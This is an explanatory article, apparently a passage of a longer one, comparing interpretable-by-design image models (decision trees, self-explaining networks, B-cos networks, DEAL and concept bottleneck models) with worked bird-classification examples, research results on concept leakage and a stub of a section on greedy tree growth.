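# Models that explain their own predictions: decision trees, self-explaining networks, B-cos networks and DEAL compared with concept bottleneck models

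## What does it mean for a model to explain itself by design?

An ante-hoc interpretable model is a machine-learning model whose explanation is part of how it makes a prediction. In post-hoc explanation, by contrast, a separate procedure reconstructs reasons for a trained model's outputs. Interest in ante-hoc models comes largely from fields such as medicine and criminal justice, where a wrong prediction can hurt someone and people want to check the reasons as well as the result. Decision trees, which sort a case through a series of simple tests, are a familiar example. From 2018 on, researchers built neural networks with the same aim, including self-explaining neural networks, concept bottleneck models and B-cos networks. DEAL, a 2024 method for fine-tuning models that link images to text, fits the definition less closely.

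### From pixels to a class score

A digital photograph is a long list of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel in each colour. A neuron, the basic unit of a neural network, has one weight for each input number. It multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the products. This sum is the dot product, $w \cdot x = w_1x_1 + \dots + w_nx_n$. It tends to be large when large inputs are multiplied by large weights of the same sign, but it can also be large simply because the numbers are big overall. Most neurons then add a constant and apply a simple nonlinear step, such as the ReLU, which turns negative results into zero.

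A layer is a set of neurons that all take the same input, and their outputs become the input of the next layer. The last layer of a bird classifier outputs one number per species, called the class score or logit. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities that sum to one.

During training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to lower the training loss, a number that measures how far the model's outputs are from the right answers. An ordinary loss does not reward computations that a person could follow. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) attributes the weakness of post-hoc methods to standard training, which optimises for prediction and does not create readable variables that are firmly tied to the prediction. A post-hoc method may still succeed on such a model, but there is no guarantee that it will.

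Many newer interpretable image models build on CLIP, a vision-language model that scores how well an image matches a text. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues at OpenAI (2021) trained two networks together on 400 million image-text pairs. An image encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and a text encoder turns a sentence into a list with the same number of entries. CLIP measures the match by cosine similarity, which is the dot product of the two lists after scaling each to length one. During training, the loss pushed this similarity up for the true pairs in a batch and down for the mismatched ones.

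To classify a bird photograph with CLIP, a user writes one sentence per species, such as "A photo of a goldfinch." CLIP computes the similarity of each sentence to the photograph, multiplies it by a learned scaling factor, and passes the results through softmax. On ImageNet, a standard benchmark of a thousand object classes, this procedure reached 76.2% accuracy without using any of the benchmark's 1.28 million labelled training images. CLIP can score a concept such as "a yellow beak" in the same way, which makes it attractive to anyone who needs concept scores but has no concept labels. Ambiguous words can cause errors, however. ImageNet has one class for the bird called a crane and another for the construction machine, and the text encoder cannot tell which is meant from the word "crane" alone.

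### Explanations after the fact

A linear model, which multiplies each input by a fixed coefficient and adds up the results, hardly needs a separate explanation. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, give three reasons: the inputs are measured quantities, each coefficient gives the size and direction of one input's effect, and the effects add up. A deep network has no fixed coefficient for a pixel, because its nonlinear steps make the pixel's effect depend on the rest of the picture.

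Post-hoc attribution methods try to recover something like those coefficients, usually as an attribution map, which assigns each pixel or region of the image a share in the output. The simplest method uses the gradient, which measures how much the class score would change if a pixel changed very slightly. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduces Integrated Gradients, which accumulates the gradients along a straight line from a neutral baseline, such as a black image, to the actual image and multiplies the result by the difference between the two images. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) uses the grids in a late layer that record where in the image various patterns occur. It weights each grid by the average gradient of the class score and adds the weighted grids into a coarse heatmap.

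Integrated Gradients integrates because the gradient at a single point can miss a variable's effect. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan give the example $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so the gradient method gives $x$ no credit, although the output would be 0 if $x$ were 0. Integrated Gradients includes the gradients between 0 and 1, so it gives $x$ full credit.

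### Four properties that come apart

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what the model actually computed. Intelligibility is the degree to which a person can understand it, faithful or not. An explanation method has stability if similar inputs receive similar explanations, and completeness if the contributions it lists add up exactly to the output. (Integrated Gradients has completeness relative to its baseline: the shares sum to the difference between the output for the image and the output for the baseline.)

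Suppose a network labels a photograph "goldfinch" with a logit of 8. Most goldfinches in its training photographs sat at garden feeders, and in this picture the feeder contributes 6 points and the bird only 2. A text generator trained on field guides might explain the label with "yellow breast, black cap", which any birdwatcher would understand but which is unrelated to the network's computation. A printout of every weight and intermediate value would be faithful but useless to a reader. Dividing the 8 points equally among all the pixels would give an explanation that is complete and as stable as the logit, but uninformative. Naming only the feeder would be faithful but incomplete, because it leaves out the other 2 points. If the network's computation changes sharply between two nearly identical photographs, a faithful explanation must change sharply too, so stable explanations depend partly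 on the model itself.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, contrast faithfulness with plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case for a judge who relies on it. They also argue that human judgement cannot measure faithfulness. To illustrate this, they imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Its users would do better at their task because the highlights look more sensible when the answer is right, but the highlights would reveal nothing about how the model reached its answer.

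Researchers therefore rely on proxies. A common one removes the features that an explanation ranks highest and measures how far the score drops. Sundararajan and his co-authors object that the score may drop merely because the altered image is unlike anything in the training data. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still treats how to validate faithfulness as an open question, because different proxies rest on different assumptions and their conclusions can vary across tasks and models.

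### Five replies to "why this species?"

A user who wants to know why the photograph came out as a goldfinch gets a different kind of reply from each design.

- A concept bottleneck model (CBM) first scores concepts, properties a person can name such as "black cap", and computes the species from those scores alone, so the reply is a list of concepts with their scores and weights.
- A decision tree gives the path of tests that this bird passed or failed on the way to its label.
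- A self-explaining neural network (SENN) gives a few concepts, often ones it has learned for itself, each with a weight that the network computes afresh for this photograph.
- A B-cos network, whose neurons respond less when weights and input point in different directions, gives an attribution map whose contributions add up to the class score.
- DEAL ("Disentangle and Localize") gives one heatmap per concept, after fine-tuning that pushes the heatmaps for "yellow breast" and "black cap" onto different parts of the bird.

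### Rudin's case against explained black boxes

The best-known argument for such designs is in Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018; journal version 2019). Rudin calls a model a "black box" if it is proprietary or too complicated for anyone to understand, and uses "explanation" in its common sense of a second model that imitates the first. Such an explanation must be wrong in some cases, because one that always matched the original could replace it. If it agrees with the black box 90% of the time, it is wrong in 10% of cases, and the user cannot tell which ones.

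Even if an imitation matches the original model's outputs, it may use different features. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race mattered in that model, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear, and that it may not depend on race except through its correlation with age and criminal history.

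This objection does not apply to attribution maps, because methods such as Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM compute them from the original network instead of imitating it. Rudin objects instead that they leave too much out. The heatmaps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" on the same photograph of a dog can look essentially alike, so the user learns where the evidence is but not what the network did with it. Data entry is a practical worry too. COMPAS takes more than 130 inputs, and if 1% of them were mistyped, more than half of all forms would contain at least one mistake.

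Rudin calls the supposed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, at least as a general rule. On data from Broward County, Florida, three if-then rules about age, sex and prior offences performed about as well as COMPAS. Rudin also expects such cases on theoretical grounds, because a finite dataset usually allows many models of nearly equal accuracy (a "Rashomon set"). If that set is large and varied, it probably contains an interpretable model. She therefore proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box when an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would only require organisations to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are.

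The evidence that interpretable models can match the accuracy of opaque ones is strongest for tables with meaningful columns, and may not carry over fully to photographs of birds. COMPAS is a poor comparison for a deep network because, by Rudin's own account, it is secret rather than complicated and would be interpretable if its owner published it. For images, Rudin points to networks that compare parts of a picture with prototypical parts of training images. These were harder to train and "approximately as accurate" as the networks they were based on. Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026) make a stronger claim in *The Standard Interpretable Model*, calling the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability an artefact of model design. They report language models that match opaque equivalents while meeting their formal conditions for interpretability. Still, one good interpretable model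 does not show that a given design loses no accuracy, so accuracy has to be measured for each design.

### A blurred line

Sokol and Vogt (2023), in *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains*, argue that transparency is necessary but not sufficient. A decision tree with thousands of branches is transparent because anyone can inspect every test, but it is too large for anyone to take in. Someone has to process it to get an explanation, for instance by extracting a short rule or comparing two neighbouring leaves to find what change would have altered the result. That processing happens after training, and an algorithm may do it, so it closely resembles post-hoc explanation. A sparse linear model has the same problem if its inputs are embedding values that people can't interpret. Even a small tree can mislead. Sokol and Vogt cite a study in which users tended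 to pick the feature at the root as the most important, which is not necessarily correct.

They propose looking at where the information comes from. An explanation drawn directly from a transparent model, using that model's own features, is truthful even if a separate algorithm retrieves it later. An explanation drawn from a substitute model is not guaranteed to be truthful. This seems right, and Rudin's main concern still stands because it was about substitutes. But the proposal undermines the habit of treating "ante-hoc" as a guarantee of truthfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg had already warned that inherent interpretability is only a claim until somebody verifies it. Their example was attention, the mechanism by which many language networks weight the words of a text. Researchers treated the weights as built-in explanations until later studies cast doubt on their faithfulness.

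Usage in the literature is correspondingly loose. *DCBM* (Prasse, Knab and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a CBM variant that needs few training images, classifies CBMs, decision trees, DEAL and B-cos networks as ante-hoc methods. It also includes LLaVA-NeXT, a vision-language model that answers questions about pictures in free text. Including LLaVA-NeXT stretches the term a long way, because a fluent sentence about a goldfinch may be the field-guide explanation described above.

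Two surveys from 2025 classify interpretable models differently. Ji, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks*, sort networks by the form of their explanations: attribution, function, concept, prototype or rule. SENN and B-cos networks both fall under attribution because each multiplies its features by coefficients that depend on the input. The survey excludes ordinary decision trees because they are not neural networks. Di Marino, Bevilacqua and colleagues (2025), in *Ante-Hoc Methods for Interpretable Deep Models*, sort methods by what the interpretable component does. They call interpretability strong if the component contributes directly to the output, and weak if it contributes only indirectly, for example by adding a term to the training loss.

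### Three questions for every design

Since the label settles so little, it is more useful to ask the same three things of each model.

The unit of explanation may be a pixel, a region, a test on a feature or a named concept, and the choice largely determines who can understand the result. A concept bottleneck model's units are easy to read, but *SIC* (2025), a paper on classifying images by similarity, points out that such a model offers no explanation in the image itself. The user learns that "black cap" affected the prediction, but not where it is in the image.

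Self-explaining models differ in which part of the computation their explanations expose. In a concept bottleneck model, it is the final step, from concepts to species, while the step from pixels to concepts usually remains an ordinary deep network. A B-cos network's map covers the whole computation from pixels to class score.

Barbiero and his co-authors distinguish two ways to link a model's explanation to its prediction. A designer can add a penalty to the training loss, which encourages the desired property without ensuring it, or build the property into the architecture, where it holds for every input, including inputs unlike the training data. SENN uses a penalty to encourage stability, and a setting controls the trade-off between stability and accuracy. In a CBM, the architecture ensures that the predicted species depends only on the concept scores. It does not ensure that the score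 labelled "black cap" measures black caps. A score can also carry other information about the species, a fault known as leakage.

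## How does a concept bottleneck model explain a prediction?

Concept bottleneck models compute the class from concept scores alone. Researchers had tried this on faces and animals by 2009, but ordinary neural networks soon became more accurate than these early versions. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) revived the idea with deep networks in *Concept Bottleneck Models* and gave it its present name.

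### Two functions and three ways to train them

Koh and colleagues write the model as $\hat y = f(g(x))$, where $g$ turns the image $x$ into $k$ concept scores and $f$ turns those scores into a class. Often $f$ is a single linear layer, but it can also be a decision tree. A designer can convert almost any image network into such a model by resizing one of its layers to $k$ neurons, one per concept, and adding a concept loss, which grows when a neuron's output differs from the label for its concept. Every training image therefore needs $k$ concept labels as well as a class label, but new images don't need concept labels because $g$ predicts them.

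The two functions can learn separately or together:

- Independent training fits $g$ to the concept labels and fits $f$ to the same true labels, so $f$ meets $g$'s mistakes only once the model is in use.
- Sequential training fits $g$ first and then fits $f$ to the scores that $g$ actually produces.
- Joint training fits both at once, minimising the class loss plus $\lambda$ times the concept loss. With $\lambda$ at zero the concept labels have no influence, and the result is an ordinary network.

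### One bird, three concepts

Suppose a goldfinch sits with its head in shadow, and a model with three concepts classifies it as either a goldfinch or a yellow warbler. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Concept | Score | Weight for goldfinch | Weight for yellow warbler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black cap | 0.2 | 4 | −2 |
| Yellow breast | 0.9 | 3 | 8 |
| Cone-shaped bill | 0.8 | 2 | −1 |

The logit for goldfinch is $4 \times 0.2 + 3 \times 0.9 + 2 \times 0.8 = 5.1$. For yellow warbler it is $-2 \times 0.2 + 8 \times 0.9 - 1 \times 0.8 = 6.0$. Softmax turns these into 29% and 71%, so the model predicts "yellow warbler". Its explanation is the list of products. The yellow breast added 7.2 points to the warbler's logit. The cap, the goldfinch's most heavily weighted concept, added only 0.8 points to the goldfinch's logit because its score was just 0.2. Each class's products add up exactly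 to its logit, so this last step has completeness.

A birdwatcher who can make out the cap changes its score from 0.2 to 1. The logits become 8.3 and 4.4, and the model now gives goldfinch a probability of 98%. Koh and colleagues call such a correction an intervention. It also shows what the model would have predicted if the cap's score had been higher.

The answer describes the model and may not hold in the world. In an example from the same paper, a model might use swelling to predict the severity of arthritis. Correcting its swelling score could improve the prediction, even if making a knee swell would not cause arthritis.

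### The first results, on birds and knees

Koh and colleagues tested the design on two datasets. CUB contains 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, and they used 112 yes-or-no concepts such as wing colour and beak shape. Because the original concept labels were noisy, they took a majority vote within each species. If most crows in the data had black wings, every crow received the label "black wings". The other dataset contained 36,369 knee X-rays, each with a severity grade for arthritis and ten clinical concepts such as bone spurs and the narrowing of the joint space. These concepts were labelled separately for each X-ray. The table gives the share of bird photographs assigned to the wrong species and the root mean square error for the knee grades, which run from 0 to 3.

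| Model | Birds: wrong species | Knees: error in grade |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 24.0% | 0.435 |
| Sequential | 24.3% | 0.418 |
| Joint | 19.9% | 0.418 |
| Ordinary network | 17.5% | 0.441 |

The bottleneck models did no worse than the ordinary network on the knees, and two to seven percentage points worse on the birds. The sequential model, trained on about a quarter of the X-rays, matched the ordinary network trained on all of them. Recovering the concepts after training was less accurate. A linear probe, which is a small model that predicts a concept from a trained network's internal values, got 9% of the bird concepts wrong, compared with 3% for the bottleneck models.

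Replacing just two of the ten knee concepts with their true values cut the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. The true values came from the dataset, so the experiment simulated a user who never misjudges a concept. User studies are needed to measure how much real people's corrections help. The independent models gained most from corrections because their $f$ was trained on true concept values. A joint knee model with a very small $\lambda$ got slightly worse when all its concepts were corrected, and the joint bird model did not improve. Giving the bird model's $f$ probabilities instead of raw logits made corrections help, but raised its error without corrections from 19.9% to 22.4%.

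In another test, each species had its own type of background during training, and the researchers swapped the backgrounds afterwards. The ordinary network then got 63% of the birds wrong and the joint bottleneck model 48%. The bottleneck model probably did better because many species share a concept like "black wings", so the concept appears against many backgrounds during training. Koh and colleagues do not expect this advantage for every set of concepts.

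The knee model is a weaker example of a self-explaining design than the bird model because its $f$ is a small three-layer network with no fixed weight per concept. A user can only find out what a concept does by changing its value. The researchers also tried a linear $f$, but it made corrections less effective, and they could not explain why.

### How a score can smuggle in the class

A concept score between 0 and 1 is meant to show how likely the concept is to be present. The score can take many values, and $f$ can use all of them.

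A concept score can carry information beyond the concept's meaning, which is called leakage. Suppose a model has to tell goldfinches from black-capped chickadees using only the concept "black cap". Both birds have the cap, so a classifier given the true concept value could only guess. But if $g$ gives 0.9 to goldfinches and 0.6 to chickadees, $f$ can compute $10 \times (\text{score} - 0.75)$ as its logit for goldfinch over chickadee. The logit is 1.5 for the goldfinch and −1.5 for the chickadee, so $f$ predicts the right species with 82% confidence each time, although anyone reading either score would conclude only that the cap is probably present.

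Under joint training, lowering the chickadee's score from 0.9 to 0.6 reduces the total loss. The change raises the usual concept loss, $-\ln(\text{score})$, by about 0.4, but Koh and colleagues weighted that loss by $\lambda = 0.01$ for the birds, so the increase adds only 0.004 to the total. Meanwhile, the class loss falls from 0.69, the value for a coin toss, to 0.20.

Leakage can also make a true correction lead to a wrong answer. If a user sees the chickadee's cap and raises the cap's score from 0.6 to 1, the logit becomes 2.5 and the model now answers "goldfinch" with 92% confidence.

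*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures leakage as the information that the exact scores add about the class once the rounded scores are known, $I(y; \hat c \mid c)$. In the example, this is one bit if the two species are equally common, because the rounded score leaves both equally likely and the exact score identifies the species.

### The evidence for leakage

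In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) trained models on the same knee X-rays, using one concept at a time. One concept should not be enough to grade a knee, and a predictor given the concept's true value had errors between 0.59 and 0.80, depending on the concept. The joint models had errors between 0.44 and 0.50, hardly worse than the 0.42 they reached with all ten concepts. Most of the information they used to grade the knee must therefore have come from something other than the named concept. Independent models had errors close to those of the predictor given true values.

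Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, found leakage even when $g$ is trained without any knowledge of the class. Their task was to tell odd from even handwritten digits using the concepts "is a four" and "is a five", on data from which they had removed all fours and fives. Both concepts were false for every image, so their true values were useless and accuracy should have been 50%. A sequentially trained model reached 69% because a concept's score depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between, for example, fours and everything else. A nine may look more like a four than a zero does, so even the scores for an absent concept carry information about the digit.

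Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, measured how often a model got all 112 bird concepts right. A joint model with $\lambda = 0.01$ named the right species in 82.1% of photographs but got all the concepts right in only 0.1%. This measure is strict, since an average error of 3% per concept means three or four mistakes per bird. Still, a model that passed only yes-or-no concepts to $f$ got all the concepts right in 68.0% of photographs and the species right in 79.5%. Corrections improved this model but made the joint models worse.

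### Remedies and what they cost

The obvious fix is to pass on only yes-or-no values (hard scores) instead of probabilities (soft scores). In the chickadee example, both birds would then get a 1, which would remove the leak. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) confirms this on artificial data whose concepts are unrelated to the class. Accuracy was high with soft scores and, as expected, fell to about 50% with hard ones.

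Using hard scores lowers accuracy by an amount that varies between experiments. In Havasi and colleagues' bird experiments, hard scores were about three points less accurate than the best joint model. Park (2026), in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, reran both kinds with a smaller network and found 67.5% accuracy for soft scores and 67.3% for hard scores on the same birds, and a gap of 1.3 points on CIFAR-100, a benchmark of small photographs in 100 classes. Hard scores can also still leak information. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts could together describe the digits surprisingly well.

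Havasi and colleagues trace the lost accuracy to two causes. One is that $g$ usually predicts each concept separately, so it cannot learn that fur and scales exclude each other. Their solution predicts the concepts one after another, taking the earlier ones into account each time. With this change, the hard bird model predicted 81.7% of species and 81.4% of complete concept lists correctly. Training took roughly five times as long as for a soft model, with 200 passes through the data at 83 seconds each instead of 60 passes at 53 seconds.

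Park does something similar by assuming that each image belongs to one of several hidden types, such as "uniformly black bird", each with its own typical combination of concepts. Correcting one concept changes how probable each type is, which shifts the remaining concept scores. In the goldfinch example, confirming the black cap could raise the score for the cone-shaped bill. On CUB, five corrections brought this model to 96.9% accuracy and an ordinary hard model to 76.8%. Both figures are inflated because all birds of a species share the same concept labels in CUB, so a few true answers narrow down the species considerably.

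The other cause is a concept list that lacks something the class depends on. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes this as the normal case in practice. Adding a side channel, a set of unnamed units that carry what the concepts miss, restores accuracy but leaves part of the prediction without a human-readable explanation.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that leakage is often worth accepting. With only 22 of the bird concepts, an independently trained model without leakage reached 47.6% accuracy. A model with 500 additional unnamed units reached 73.3% and predicted the named concepts almost equally well. It also responded better to corrections, because its training included an extra loss that measured the class error with all named concepts set to their true values. Without such a loss, several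 leaky models hardly responded to corrections. Of the five concepts with the largest weights for each species, an average of 4.3 were the same in both models, about as many as between two runs of the model without leakage.

This is good evidence that leakage need not ruin interventions, but weaker evidence that the explanations are equally good. The unnamed units raised accuracy by 26 points, and a list of 22 concepts doesn't show what those units contributed to a particular prediction. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a model limited to an insufficient concept list also gives partial explanations, and is less accurate. Such a model's concepts do only partly account for the species. But an ante-hoc model is meant to show how it reached its prediction, and the model without leakage has an advantage here because its $f$ used only the listed concepts.

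### Where concepts come from when nobody labels them

Labelling 112 concepts on thousands of photographs is expensive, and most datasets have no such labels, so in much of the later work researchers try to do without them. *What's in the Bottle?*, a survey by Knab, Steinmann and colleagues published in May 2026, found two papers on concept bottleneck models from 2020 and fifty from 2025. It separates two decisions that earlier work often treated as one: which concepts to use and what they mean, and how the model detects them in the data. The architecture also works for text. In one of the survey's examples, a language model version scores a restaurant review for concepts such as "overpriced" and "amazing flavors" and uses the scores to predict whether the review is positive.

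Label-free CBM, which Oikarinen and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a language model to list concepts that might help recognise each class. After filtering the list, it trains a concept layer on top of an existing image network so that the layer's outputs follow CLIP's similarity scores for each image and concept, which replace human concept labels. A linear layer with few non-zero weights then predicts the class.

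The scores are harder to interpret than probabilities, however. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) reports that CLIP's scores on CIFAR-10, a benchmark with ten classes, average 15 on a scale where a perfect match would be 100, and that 90% of them lie between 11 and 19. A score of 17 is therefore high, but a user cannot tell from it whether the concept is present. For the same reason, a user cannot correct a score by simply entering 1 for "present". Park points out that someone must first decide which activation value to use for a correction.

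Park also warns that CLIP's scores may not reflect what an individual image shows. A goldfinch photographed from behind might score high on "yellow breast", even though its breast is hidden, because the two appear together in the captions CLIP learned from. A language model may also suggest concepts that are impossible to see. De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, found "warm to the touch" among the concepts for photographs of skin lesions.

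VLG-CBM, a 2024 design by Srivastava and colleagues, replaces CLIP's scores with the findings of an object detector, which has to locate the concept in the image. To save computing time, it looks for a concept only in images of the classes to which the language model assigned it. This shortcut leaks class labels badly, because a concept that can be positive for only one species is nearly a label for that species. When De Santis and colleagues replaced the concepts with random phrases such as "bird pizza", the model still matched an ordinary network while using one or two of these phrases per prediction. Searching for every concept in every image removed the shortcut, but they estimate that this would take about 300 days on a single graphics processor for ImageNet.

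**Concepts from image regions.** DCBM, the design by Prasse and colleagues, starts from pictures. It takes 50 training images per class (for CUB, which is small, all of them) and uses ready-made segmentation or detection models to cut out regions such as a wing, a head or a branch. CLIP's image encoder turns each region into an embedding. A clustering algorithm, k-means, then groups similar regions, typically into 2,048 clusters, and the centre $c_j$ of each cluster becomes a concept. For a new image with embedding $f(x)$, the concept score is

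$$a_j(x) = \frac{\langle f(x), c_j\rangle}{\lVert c_j\rVert^2},$$

which measures how far the image's embedding extends in the direction of the cluster centre. (Here $f$ stands for CLIP's image encoder.) A linear layer with a penalty on its weights predicts the class.

The method names each cluster only at the end, using the nearest entry from a list of common English words. Prasse and colleagues prefer this order because CLIP places images and texts in different areas of its embedding space, so a text is a poor starting point for a visual concept. A user can look at the regions in a cluster and judge whether the name fits. The user can also remove a concept such as "stone" before training if it reflects the background rather than the object. On ImageNet, the method needs 96% fewer images to form its concepts than other methods that derive them from data. Clustering and training take between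 five minutes and two hours on one graphics processor.

**Concepts from inside a network.** A trained network may already respond to useful properties, but a single neuron often responds to several unrelated ones. A sparse autoencoder tries to pull them apart. It is a small network that learns to reproduce its own input by way of a hidden layer in which only a few units are active at a time. For a list of internal values $a$, it computes

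$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_E^\top(a - b_D) + b_E\big), \qquad \hat a = W_D^\top h + b_D,$$

where the matrices $W$ and the constants $b$ are learned. Training minimises $\lVert a - \hat a\rVert^2 + \lambda_{\mathrm{SAE}} \lVert h\rVert_1$. The squared distance pushes the copy $\hat a$ towards the original, and the sum of the hidden values, $\lVert h\rVert_1$, pushes most of them to zero. If all goes well, each hidden unit ends up responding to one recognisable thing.

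DN-CBM (Rao and colleagues, 2024) trains a sparse autoencoder on CLIP's activations and uses the hidden units as concepts. Each unit is named after the text whose embedding is closest to it. Mechanistic CBM, by De Santis and colleagues, applies the autoencoder to an ordinary classifier that already performs the task. In their bird model, about eight hidden units are active per image on average. To name a unit, GPT-4.1, a commercial model that accepts images, receives ten images that activate the unit strongly and ten that do not, and generates a short name for the difference.

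The name is only a guess about what the unit does, so De Santis and colleagues train a new concept layer instead of using the unit itself as the concept. GPT-4.1 marks the named concept as present or absent on up to a thousand images, and the layer learns from these marks. Naming and marking cost about 16 US cents per concept, for 278 concepts on the birds and 2,648 on ImageNet. In a test on CUB, the marks agreed with the human labels only 69% of the time, though many of those labels are unreliable.

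### Accuracy at equal sparsity

Comparing the accuracy of these models can mislead, because a large enough bottleneck no longer limits the information that reaches the final layer. Suppose the underlying network describes an image by 512 numbers and each concept score is a weighted sum of them. From 512 different scores, a linear layer can generally recover the original numbers, whatever the concepts are called. Consistent with this, earlier studies found that random words could match the accuracy of carefully chosen concepts.

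Restricting how many concepts a prediction may use makes this harder. The number of effective concepts (NEC), introduced by Srivastava and colleagues, is the average number of non-zero weights per class. De Santis and colleagues object that in a task with three classes, an NEC of 5 limits the whole model to at most 15 concepts, though different images of one class may call for different concepts. They propose the number of contributing concepts (NCC). For each image and class, they rank the concepts by the absolute value of their contribution (score times weight) and count how many are needed to cover 95% of the total. The NCC is the average of this count over all images and classes.

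The goldfinch logit of 5.1 had contributions of 2.7, 1.6 and 0.8. The two largest cover only 84% of the logit, so this prediction needs all three concepts. A model with an NCC of 5 needs five concepts per prediction on average, few enough for a person to reasonably read.

The table shows the percentage of correct predictions at an NCC of 5. The skin-lesion data come from ISIC 2018, which has seven classes. The VLG-CBM results are for the version without the leaking shortcut.

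| Model | Birds (CUB) | Skin lesions | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 76.7 | 79.4 | 76.2 |
| Mechanistic CBM | 73.7 | 72.8 | 72.2 |
| VLG-CBM | 69.1 | 64.6 | too costly |
| Label-free CBM | 58.1 | 61.4 | 62.2 |
| DN-CBM | 48.1 | 43.9 | 60.2 |

Mechanistic CBM trails the network from which it took its concepts by 3.0 points on birds, 6.6 on skin lesions and 4.0 on ImageNet. When predictions can use more concepts, the gaps shrink to between 2.5 and 3.9 points, averaged over NCC values from 5 to 30. The older designs lose much more when their explanations have to be short. DN-CBM's result is not quite comparable because it works only with CLIP and so starts from a different network.

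A small gap is encouraging only if the model's accuracy comes from the concepts. At an NCC of 3 to 5, Mechanistic CBM did better on the birds with real concepts than with random words. At 10 or more, the difference largely disappeared. Even at low values, the model performed far above chance with random words, so sparsity limits leakage but does not eliminate it, as De Santis and colleagues acknowledge. The results also depend on which model does the labelling. When an openly available model replaced GPT-4.1, accuracy at an NCC of 5 fell by about two points on the birds and by 15 on ImageNet.

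### The unexplained step from pixels to concepts

All these explanations begin with the concept scores, which still come from an ordinary deep network. De Santis and colleagues consider this a limitation of concept bottleneck models in general. They know of no systematic way to check whether a model has learned a concept as intended or relies on something that often appears with it.

A concept bottleneck model can predict concepts accurately without detecting them in the image. On CUB, every bird of a species has the same concept labels, so a network could get all 112 right by recognising the species and outputting its labels. It would then predict the species' usual leg colour even when the legs are hidden. Margeloiu and colleagues found signs of this when they computed attribution maps for individual concepts. The map for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and the maps for "leg color"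 missed the legs, in both independently and jointly trained models. They add that the attribution methods may be at fault. A concept predictor made of B-cos layers would produce such maps from its own computation, without a separate attribution method.

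## How does a decision tree explain a prediction?

A decision tree is a set of questions in which each answer determines the next question. A case starts at the root, the first question, and follows one branch after each answer until it reaches a leaf. The leaf gives the prediction, usually the most common class among the training cases that reached it. If people understand the inputs, the tree has no hidden step like the one from pixels to concepts in a concept bottleneck model.

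Suppose a decision tree identifies birds from a birdwatcher's checklist. It first tests whether the bird has a black cap. If it doesn't, the tree predicts "yellow warbler". If it does, the tree tests whether the bird has a yellow breast, and predicts "goldfinch" if it does and "chickadee" if it doesn't. The explanation for a goldfinch prediction is its path through the tree, "black cap, yellow breast". This explanation is faithful because those two tests were the whole computation.

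A concept bottleneck model with a linear last layer weighs all its concepts together, so strong evidence on one can make up for weak evidence on another. A tree can't compensate in this way. If the birdwatcher misses a goldfinch's cap in the shadow, the tree predicts "yellow warbler" whatever the bill looks like. A path can also omit what a person would mention first. The warbler's path is just "no black cap", which is also true of a swan, but it is enough here because the tree only has to distinguish three species.

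### Growing a tree one question at a time

The standard way to learn a tree is greedy: the algorithm picks the question that looks best now and never reconsiders it. CART, which Breiman and his co-authors published in 1984, usually judges a question by Gini impurity. For a group in which class $k$ makes up a share $p_k$, this is

$$G = 1 - \sum_k p_k^2,$$

the probability that two cases drawn at random from the group (putting the first one back) belong to different classes. It is zero for a group with only one class.

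A group of five goldfinches and five yellow warblers has an impurity of $1 - 0.5^2 - 0.5^2 = 0.50$. One question splits them into a group of four goldfinches and one warbler and a group of one goldfinch and four warblers. Each group has an impurity of $1 - 0.8^2 - 0.2^2 = 0.32$, so the average is also 0.32. Another question splits them into a group of three goldfinches, with an impurity of zero, and a group of two goldfinches and five warblers, with an impurity of about 0.41. The average weighted by group size is $0.3 \times 0 + 0.7 \times 0.41 \approx 0.29$. CART picks the second question because its average impurity is lower.

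If the tree stopped here, either question would misclassify two of the ten birds. The second scores better on Gini impurity because it puts three birds of the same class in one group and leaves both errors in the other, where a further question might correct them.

CART then repeats the procedure within each group. For a measurement such as bill length, it tries thresholds between neighbouring values. It stops splitting a group that is pure or too small, and can then prune branches that add little. Other greedy algorithms, such as ID3 and C4.5, work in much the same way but use entropy instead of Gini impurity.

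### Where greedy growth fails

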